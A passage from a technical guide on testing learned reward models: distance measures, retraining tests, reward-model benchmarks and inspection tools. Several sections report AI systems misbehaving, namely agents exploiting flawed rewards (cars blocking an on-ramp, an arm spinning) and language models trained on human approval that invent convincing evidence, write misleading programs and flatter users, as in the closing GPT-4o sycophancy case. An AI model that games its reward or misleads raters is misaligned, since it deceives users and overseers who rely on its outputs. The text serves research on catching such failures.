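STARC did best in both columns, but the choice of version mattered about as much as the choice of measure. The best version of DARD slightly outperformed standard STARC, and the worst rescaled version of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.052. All three best versions add up absolute differences, and the EPIC and DARD versions also give more weight to likely moves. This suggests that much of STARC's lead comes from ignoring moves that can't happen. Rescaling was essential, because without it STARC's correlation with regret never exceeded 0.18.

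The reward functions in this test were random tables of numbers, not models fitted to human feedback. The environments were also small enough for exact calculation. Skalse and colleagues' second experiment, in Reacher, had to estimate the distances from samples:

| Compared with the environment reward | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
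| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The opposite reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the first estimate is too high because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling. A designer who saw only that estimate, 0.90, could easily reject a perfect reward model.

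### Choosing a measure and its coverage

It makes sense to choose the measure by where the agent will work, and then spend most of the effort on coverage:

1. **Choose the measure.** If the environment will stay the same, or the designer can simulate the new one, STARC has the strongest guarantees. DARD is an alternative if a good one-step model of the environment is available and neighbouring moves have clearly different rewards. EPIC is the better choice for hand-written functions and for changes that nobody can simulate.
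2. **Check whether impossible moves dominate.** Fit the same reward model twice to the same labels, from different random starting values. If the two copies are far apart by EPIC but close by DARD, their rewards for impossible moves probably explain the difference. A model that uses only the state and action avoids this problem, but EPIC then can't cancel shaping that depends on the next state.
3. **Build the coverage from several sources.** Combine random behaviour, expert behaviour, mixtures that switch between them, and agents saved at different stages of training. Compute the distance for each source separately as well as for the whole. If one source gives a much larger distance, as the mixture did for Mirage, watch the steps that cause it.
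4. **Calibrate the scale.** Measure the environment reward against a shaped copy of itself and against its opposite, with the same samples. In Reacher, this would have shown that an estimate of 0.90 was as good as a perfect reward could get.
5. **Repeat the estimate on fresh samples.** A wide spread means that rare steps determine the result.
6. **Use the distances to rank reward models.** Discard the ones that are clearly far away, and train policies on the few that remain.

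If the environment reward takes a lot of computation, a stand-in that takes less can replace it in most of these comparisons. EPIC, DARD and STARC all obey the triangle inequality, so if a model is 0.10 from the stand-in and the stand-in is 0.05 from the environment reward, the model is at most 0.15 from the environment reward. This bound holds only if all the distances use the same coverage.

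## Training new policies and scoring them by environment return

A distance can rule out bad reward models, but the designer wants to know how a robot behaves after training on a good one. The most direct way to find out is the *retraining test*, in which the designer freezes the reward model, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by environment reward.

The policy that trained while people were giving labels never had to rely on the finished reward model alone, so scoring that policy is not enough to test the model. The policy trained on a series of reward models while people kept labelling its latest behaviour, so each model only had to be right about what the policy was doing at the time. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per game but fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000. A new policy starts with random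 behaviour, and those 3,000 labels may include none for such behaviour.

### The protocol

1. Freeze the reward model, including any rescaling of its output.
2. Train several new policies on it, each from different random starting values. Use the algorithm and number of steps that produced the original policy, then repeat with more steps.
3. Train the same number of policies on environment reward with the same settings, and run some policies that act at random.
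4. Turn off exploration and measure each policy's average environment return over many episodes.
5. Repeat all this for several reward models, each from a separate run of reward learning, because a single one may be lucky.

Returns are easier to read on a common scale. If $J$ is a policy's average environment return, its score is

$$\frac{J(\text{new policy}) - J(\text{random})}{J(\text{trained on environment reward}) - J(\text{random})} .$$

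If random behaviour earns −40, training on environment reward earns 60 and the new policy earns 35, the score is (35 + 40)/(60 + 40), or 0.75. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead set zero at the return of a modest policy that the designer already has, so a negative score means that the new policy is worse than the old one.

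Suppose a reward model ruins one new policy in five. Three new policies will all look fine about half the time, and it takes 14 to bring that chance below 5%. The average score can also hide a failure, since four policies that score 1 and one that scores −1 average the same as five mediocre policies that each score 0.6, so it is best to report every score.

The test needs no new labels, but it can take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a day of training on one Atari game cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, training ten new policies for a day each would have cost about seven times as much as the labels.

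### When the score is low

Either training failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, or it found that behaviour and the behaviour is bad. To tell which, the designer can compute every policy's return under both rewards, with a policy trained on environment reward as the reference. Here are some invented numbers:

| Policy | Environment return | Return under the reward model |
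|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 100 | 50 |
| New policy, case A | 30 | 20 |
| New policy, case B | 30 | 80 |
| New policy, case C | 30 | 50 |

In case A, training failed. The reference policy earns 50 under the reward model, so a policy with a much higher predicted return exists, and the algorithm didn't find it. More training or more exploration may help. The reward model may still be wrong, because a better algorithm might find a policy like the one in case B. A useful follow-up is to continue training from the reference policy with the reward model frozen. If the environment return stays near 100, the difficulty was in finding good behaviour. If it falls while the predicted return rises, the reward model is wrong as well.

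In case B, the reward model is wrong, and more training will probably make things worse. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm was an example. In case C, the reward model is also wrong, because it gives the same return to a good policy and a poor one, so training could end with either.

In a small task, a program can calculate the best policy under the reward model exactly, which rules out case A.

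The next step is to find out why the reward model is wrong. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, consider three causes: the model doesn't fit its labels, the labels contain mistakes, or the raters want something other than the game score. They checked the fit directly, compared human labels with simulated ones, and added random mistakes to the simulated labels. Their human raters made mistakes on 5–10% of labels. Mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot of harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to explore a long series of rooms.

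A reward model can be useful even if its loss on the labels is high. The cross-entropy loss on a tie is at least 0.69 even for a perfect model, so games with many ties have a high loss. In the driving game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agents played well. Points in Enduro build up continuously, so two clips that look the same can differ by a point, and the simulated rater always preferred the higher-scoring one. The reward model missed many of these differences but learned that crashes are bad.

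### The first tests: Christiano and colleagues

The experiments that made this kind of scoring standard scored the original policies. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels per task, and on seven Atari games with 5,500 per game. The raters were mostly contractors who read a short description of the task and took 3–5 seconds per comparison. The researchers blacked out the score on the Atari screen because a neural network could otherwise learn to read it.

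On the robot tasks, 700 simulated labels were enough to nearly match training on environment reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to agents trained on the game score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a great deal but never matched agents trained on the game score. A set of human labels often worked about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. In Q*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

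Ant, a four-legged robot, learned better from human labels than from simulated ones. The instructions told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The environment reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful. In Enduro, training on human feedback also worked better than training on the game score, because people rewarded progress. With 1,400 simulated labels, robots trained on learned rewards did slightly better on average than those trained on the environment reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a learned reward can be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success.

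These comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single run and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. They also don't test whether the finished reward model can train a new policy. A possible problem appeared in one experiment that used only labels from the start of training. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

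### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents recordings of an expert player and between 1,133 and 6,800 preference labels. The agents first learned to imitate the expert and then trained on a reward model. Most of the labels came from a program that compared clips by game score. The table compares agents that had 6,800 of these labels with agents that had the same recordings but trained on the game score. The reward models in the table also had extra, automatically generated labels that marked the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

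| Game | Trained on reward model | Trained on game score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward led to a higher score in two games and a lower one in seven, which is respectable given that the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The worst result, in Seaquest, is partly due to the set-up. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but the researchers had joined all the episodes into one and replaced each game over with a small penalty, which the agent could make up for by staying down and shooting more enemies. Preference labels also carry little information about the size of a reward, because a clip worth 10 points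 gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100.

To check how well the rewards matched, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game's reward, summed over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps. A perfect match would put all the points on a straight line. In Q*bert, the reward from the model trained on human labels did not distinguish between colouring one tile and colouring two over 25 steps, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps. A coarse match over short periods can still do harm, because in some games the agent can exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

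Human labels beat simulated ones only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in three:

- In Breakout and Pong, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. It could then pay to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised deaths, which cost nothing in the game score, and the agent became passive.

The raters also seemed to favour clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction. This trapped agents in repetitive behaviour, similar to the positive circuits that generous praise creates. As a result, extra human guidance, which had helped in Ant and Enduro, made results worse here.

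For the retraining test, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement over the original training, even though the new agent had a good reward model from the first step. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got much worse. In those three games, predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, as in case B.

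The original agents probably found some of the same loopholes. But during normal training, the rater soon saw clips of the bad behaviour, and the next version of the reward model gave it less reward. The researchers saw the score drop temporarily in some of these runs, especially when labels were noisy, but found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. This is good evidence for continuing to collect labels during training. It also means that an original policy's good performance is only weak evidence that the final reward model is good.

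### Better original policies, worse new ones

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focus mainly on the retraining test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that if a reward model can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward function. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of agent, though it may not matter to someone who only needs the original policy in its original environment.

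Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward with little effort. Reward learning ran for 50 rounds and used 2,000 simulated comparisons. The researchers varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50 new policies.

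Longer training gave better original policies but worse new ones. Scoring only the original policies would have favored the 8-million-step setting, whose reward models were the worst at training new policies.

The likely reason, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis, is that the 8-million-step reward models had far fewer examples of how a bad run turns into a good one. A policy that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. The 8-million-step data therefore had mostly high-return clips, while the 1-million-step data had the same number of labels but covered the whole range of returns. A new policy needs the missing examples because it starts by running badly. Adding clips from early policies to the 8-million-step data would directly test whether the new policies' returns recover.

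In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, however, longer training did not noticeably hurt the new policies, although the EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that in such a simple task the original policy either finds the best route or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

### Five reward models instead of one

McKinney and colleagues looked at a different cause of failure in a task called "stay inside". A 20-by-20 grid has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a two-square gap in the wall, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outside. They calculated the new policies directly from the learned rewards, so any failure had to come from the reward model.

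With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than their original policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies were about equally good with one reward model or five, so scoring them would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

A made-up example shows why averaging can help so much. Suppose inside squares have a learned reward of 10, and the learned rewards of 200 outside squares are random errors around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that at least one outside square has a higher learned reward than the inside squares is 99%. If five models make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is about 2.2, and the chance drops to less than 0.1%.

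Averaging reward models can't remove the errors they share, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with language models. McKinney and colleagues warn that what works in small tasks with simple rewards may not work in large ones.

### Recent results

Researchers who fit a reward model to a fixed set of recordings routinely run the retraining test, because they have no original policy to score. Kharyal and colleagues ran it with simulated ratings in three robot tasks. In each of five runs, they fitted a reward model, trained an agent on it in an environment with a new random seed, and compared its return with that of agents trained on environment reward. In every task, agents trained with their method, R4, learned significantly faster or reached a higher final return than agents trained with the older rating-based method.

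Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method for correcting a flawed hand-written reward function. It alternates between training a policy on the current reward and collecting preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then learns a correction to add to the reward, mostly lowering the reward for bad behaviour that the original function overrated. The tasks included setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient, and controlling self-driving cars that merge onto a motorway. In the motorway task, the hand-written reward was average speed, and cars trained on it blocked the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't join and slow them down.

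New policies trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in all three tasks. When the researchers kept training them for much longer than during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the pandemic and motorway tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but the insulin reward reliably produced good policies only when training was limited.

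### False passes and false alarms

The insulin reward would have been a *false pass* if the researchers had stopped early, because the first policies didn't reach the reward model's error. A weak learning algorithm can also hide errors. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hand-written rewards in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. The designer should therefore run the test with the strongest algorithm and the longest training that anyone plans to use.

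A reward model can also pass because the test environment is too easy. Suppose the charger is always at the right end of the corridor, and the reward model has learned to give a point for every step to the right. New policies will walk straight to the charger and get a perfect score. Tasks that end when the robot falls have a similar weakness, as mentioned earlier.

A *false alarm* is a low score for a good reward model. The most common cause is probably a training failure, as in case A. Ibarz and colleagues found their algorithm very sensitive to the scale of the reward, so they regularly rescaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it can stop the algorithm from finding it. The designer should try a few scales before concluding that the reward model is bad.

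The environment reward may also be the problem. Raters who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge had a reasonable preference that the game score doesn't reflect, so part of the low score comes from a disagreement about the goal. A reward model can also pass with a perfect score and still train a robot that runs the cat over, because the corridor's environment reward has no penalty for hitting the cat. A few episodes of every new policy are worth watching, even when the policy passes.

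### Changing the environment

Moving the charger to the other end is enough to expose the reward model that gives points for steps to the right. More generally, the designer can change the environment, train new policies there on the frozen reward model, and compare them with policies trained there on environment reward. Gleave and colleagues did this by moving the wall in their maze.

It helps to run the original policy in the changed environment too. If it does as well as the new policies, the change was too small to show any benefit from having a reward model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It learns rewards from an expert's demonstrations, trains a separate policy for each version of the environment, and compares the results with imitation methods that use one policy everywhere. It reports the worst loss across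 versions, which is a good choice because an average can hide a disastrous result in one version. *ConTraIRL* (2026), which also learns from demonstrations, changes both the environment's behavior and the goal, and tests the reward on new combinations of the two.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on rewards learned from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, which their method treats as evidence about one underlying reward function. They kept the learned rewards fixed, changed how the environment behaves, and trained new policies. Policies trained on rewards from several types of feedback were more robust to the change than those trained on rewards from a single type, plausibly because each type lacks different information. Demonstrations, for example, reveal little about behaviour that an expert avoids, while a stop shows that something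 has gone wrong.

A low score in a changed environment is harder to interpret, because the change may have made the reward model's inputs unfamiliar without changing the goal. Testing small changes one at a time makes it easier to find out which ones cause the reward model to fail.

### Why simulated raters flatter a method

In most of these experiments, the same environment reward produced the simulated labels and scored the policies, so the labels and the scores are based on the same goal. The simulated rater's mistakes also often follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model assumes. A method can do very well under these conditions and then fail with human raters who care more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

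The review mentioned earlier comes from *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024). Fewer than half of the 45 studies reviewed had tested their algorithm on outsiders, and only 41% of those included non-experts, so at most about one study in five shows how a method works with ordinary users.

Simulated raters are still useful for testing whether a method can work at all, but the designer should then repeat the test with people. The difference between the two results shows the combined effect of human mistakes and different goals. This effect can be positive, as it was in Ant and Beamrider.

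Muslimani and Taylor tested their own method with 16 people. Before anyone gives feedback, the method trains the reward model on random behaviour labelled with the lowest possible reward. Participants compared clips of two simple balancing tasks, giving 40 labels for one and 48 for the other. In both tasks, the method learned faster or reached a higher final return than PEBBLE, the method it builds on. The researchers chose these tasks because they need few labels, so the study provides little evidence about harder ones. They also scored the original policies rather than new ones. Similarly, the 50 people in the Pref-GUIDE study trained agents that kept learning after the people left, instead of starting from scratch. R4's eight-person study is rare in combining real raters with new policies.

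## Checking a reward model where there is no environment reward

The retraining test needs an environment reward to score the new policies. A chatbot that drafts letters or gives advice about family disputes has no such reward, so the designer needs a substitute. The best substitutes are those most independent of the feedback used to train the reward model, because a check can't expose an error it shares. For example, if the reward model has learned from its raters to favour flattery, the new policy will give flattering answers, and similar raters will approve when asked whether they like them.

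### Tasks with known answers

Mathematics problems, programming tasks with unit tests and questions about a text have right answers that don't depend on how persuasive a response is. The designer can hide these answers, train a policy on the reward model, and count how many of the policy's responses are right. This is the retraining test with correctness in place of environment reward.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used such tasks to compare what people approve of with what is correct. In one task, a language model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

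The researchers used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the stories, they based one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest unit tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

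Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
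| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct responses barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters did worse than chance. They put in as much effort after training as before, using the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained models' programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote.

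Approval can rise even when the responses are no more accurate. Suppose half the responses are right both before and after training, and raters always approve 70% of the right ones. If they approve 40% of the wrong ones before training and 65% after, overall approval rises from 55% to 67.5%. The correction for a yes/no judge makes the result more misleading if it uses error rates measured before training. It gives $(0.675 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4 - 0.3)$, or 92% correct, when the true figure is still 50%.

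### A dispute about the experiment

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the study's code. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. When the critics reran the training, the policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

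They then repeated the case with the general reward model, but switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened stories, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the predicted reward rose.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often shortens long texts, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because a person in a hurry can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but it is much less convincing for the policy, which had to answer questions about a story it mostly hadn't seen.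 Such a policy can't increase its reward by being right more often, so it can only do so by becoming more persuasive.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

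The dispute also shows why known answers are useful. Without them, the 6 to 9 point rise in approval on the story questions would have looked like progress. But accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, which was a sign that something was wrong in either the reward or the code.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that training on human feedback made a model's responses more satisfying but less honest. After the training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, a rise of 48% over the untrained version. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

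The main weakness of checking against known answers is that it covers only tasks that have them. A reward model that trains a policy to be honest about mathematics may still train it to flatter users about their poetry. The designer can reduce this gap by choosing tasks where the suspected bias leads to a wrong answer, such as questions in which the user confidently states something false.

### Slower and better-informed judges

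If a task has no known answer, the next best reference is a more careful judgement than the one that trained the reward model. Known answers and careful judgements are not sharply distinct. For example, the "right" answers to Wen and colleagues' story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

Careful judges are expensive, so the designer should give them only a sample of responses, including those with the highest predicted reward and some chosen at random. Hurried raters judge the same responses, and the designer tracks how often they approve ones that the careful judges reject. If this rate rises during training, the policy is getting better at fooling people.

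This doesn't take many judgements if the effect is large. The designer needs about 65 wrong responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 65%, as in the first row of the table. If half of all responses are wrong, the careful judges have to assess about 130 responses per policy. Wen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $3 for each three-minute verdict on a story, so the hurried judgements for such a comparison would cost less than $800. Experts who need an hour per response would cost far more.

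Giving judges more time reduces mistakes caused by haste, but it doesn't help with values or misconceptions that all the judges share. A persuasive but wrong argument can also mislead experts. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples may be misled just as their raters were.

People can judge an assistant's work better once they know how it turned out. In the earlier example of the assistant that hides error messages when it fails to install software, an expert who reads the blank log can't judge much better than the user, but anyone can tell the next day that the software doesn't run. However, outcomes take time to appear, and other events affect them too. *RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating what would happen and collecting feedback in hindsight, and reports that this reduces misalignment. The check then depends on the simulation, which can be wrong.

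### Benchmarks of reward models

A benchmark tests the reward model directly, without training a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so developers can't have trained on them.

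In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses, and it passes if it gives the highest score to the only good one. Random guessing passes 25% of the time. This format is harder than comparing pairs. If a reward model ranks each pair correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it scores the good response above all three bad ones only about 51% of the time.

The sixth domain, "Ties", includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. The test checks that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model favored "red" over the other right answers, training could push a policy to say "red" every time.

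The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as writing a response without the letter "u". To find out whether these scores matter, Malik and colleagues used reward models in two ways:

- **Choosing among responses.** They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The average quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.
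- **Training a policy.** They trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

The second result holds only for reward models that suited the policy. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Reward models built on Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve it, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

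Other researchers have also found only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer responses, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept response length stable. Weaknesses such as this length bias mattered more for the final policy than RewardBench scores did.

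*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two reward models that had similar scores on several benchmarks. Predicted reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions. The other's performance collapsed.

### Accurate but too flat to train on

Razin and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason accuracy predicts training results so poorly. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. If the reward model gives nearly the same reward to every response the policy is likely to write, these changes are tiny, even if it ranks those responses perfectly.

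Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. Reward model A scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and reward model B scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the responses correctly, but the *reward variance*, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is 1,600 times larger for A. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

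$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

This minimum is about 12 times longer for B than for A. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the predicted one, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much on either.

Multiplying B's rewards by 40 would fix this example, so the paper puts all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A single multiplier can't fix a reward model that gives responses clearly different rewards on some prompts and nearly equal rewards on others. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, so it should be less affected, but it also magnifies the reward model's errors on prompts where the rewards are nearly equal.

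In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used a gold reward model as the reference. They built one reward model that ranked every response exactly as the gold model did, but with smaller gaps between the scores. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary models worked better than training on the gold reward itself.

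After one round, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward functions, including the artificial one, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model eventually misdirects the policy. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in predicted reward, but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

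Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another. But for picking the best of several responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predict how well a reward model selects responses much better than they predict how well it works in training.

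*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper from the same research group, identifies another problem with counting all ranking errors equally. It describes a policy that starts out much more likely to give a mediocre response than an excellent one. Training on correct rewards first makes the mediocre response dominant, and the policy can keep giving it for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response as terrible prevents this.

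The group therefore tried an accuracy score that ignores some mistakes. If a reward model gives the higher score to the worse of two responses, but that score is still below the policy's average, the mistake doesn't count, because training will make that response less likely anyway. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the new score usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

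A benchmark can rule out very weak reward models. The designer should also compute the reward variance on the policy's own responses, which requires no labels. The only good way to choose among the remaining reward models is still to train a policy with each one and check its responses against known answers or with careful judges.

### Inspecting the reward model

A designer can also try to find out what the reward model responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses two tools for this. The first is a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of an image that affect the reward most. The researchers made these maps either by calculating how the reward changes with each pixel or by blurring one region at a time. A map suggests a hypothesis about what the model has learned, which they then tested with *counterfactual inputs*, images they edited by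 hand.

In one test, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which disappeared from view when the agent covered it. The researchers fitted a reward model directly to these points, so the training data contained no human errors. The saliency map showed that the model ignored the image from before the move, which was needed to tell where the goal had been. They suspected that the model gave 1 point whenever no goal was visible. When they deleted the goal from the image, the model gave a reward close to 1, as if the agent had reached it. With many goals on the screen, it gave a negative reward to an agent that had just reached one.

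In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display. Any change in the digits meant that the agent had just scored, so detecting a change was enough, without reading the digits. In Breakout, where the display changes one step too late to be useful, the model relied on the ball.

However, finding a strange rule in a reward model doesn't show that a policy trained on it will behave badly. The researchers put their goal-square model into a new grid with two goals, where its rewards were clearly wrong. New policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because covering a goal was still the best way to have fewer goals in view. The same reward model would fail if the grid contained a button that deleted all the goals. Saliency maps show when the reward changes, but not which behaviour has the highest total reward, which is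 what the policy depends on.

Shaping adds to the confusion, because a simple reward function can look complicated after it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore search for the simplest equivalent reward before looking at it. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of simplicity. One version favours rewards close to zero, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.
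2. Add shaping, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, to the learned reward, with an adjustable potential $\Phi$.
3. Adjust $\Phi$ by gradient descent until the result is as simple as possible, and plot it.

In the corridor, the shaped rewards for the direct walk were 8, 7 and −10, and the original rewards were −1, −1 and 10. The absolute values add up to 25 for the shaped rewards and 12 for the originals, so the search would choose the originals over the shaped rewards.

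Jenner and Gleave disguised simple grid rewards with shaping, and the method recovered something close to the originals. When they applied it to rewards learned from simulated preferences, the results were still noisy and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. Shaping couldn't remove that noise, so it was probably real error in the learned reward. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, the method made learned rewards much easier to read, though still noisy.

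These experiments used grids, simple games and a toy car. Counterfactual inputs are the easiest of these tools to adapt to language models. A designer can give the reward model two versions of a response that differ only in an opening compliment, or in whether they agree with the user, and see which scores higher. The test is quick, but it can find only faults that someone thinks to test for.

Inspecting a trained policy's internal activity also has limits. One detector that reads this activity had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a language model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried it on incorrect programs from their own policy, it did little better than guessing.

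### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

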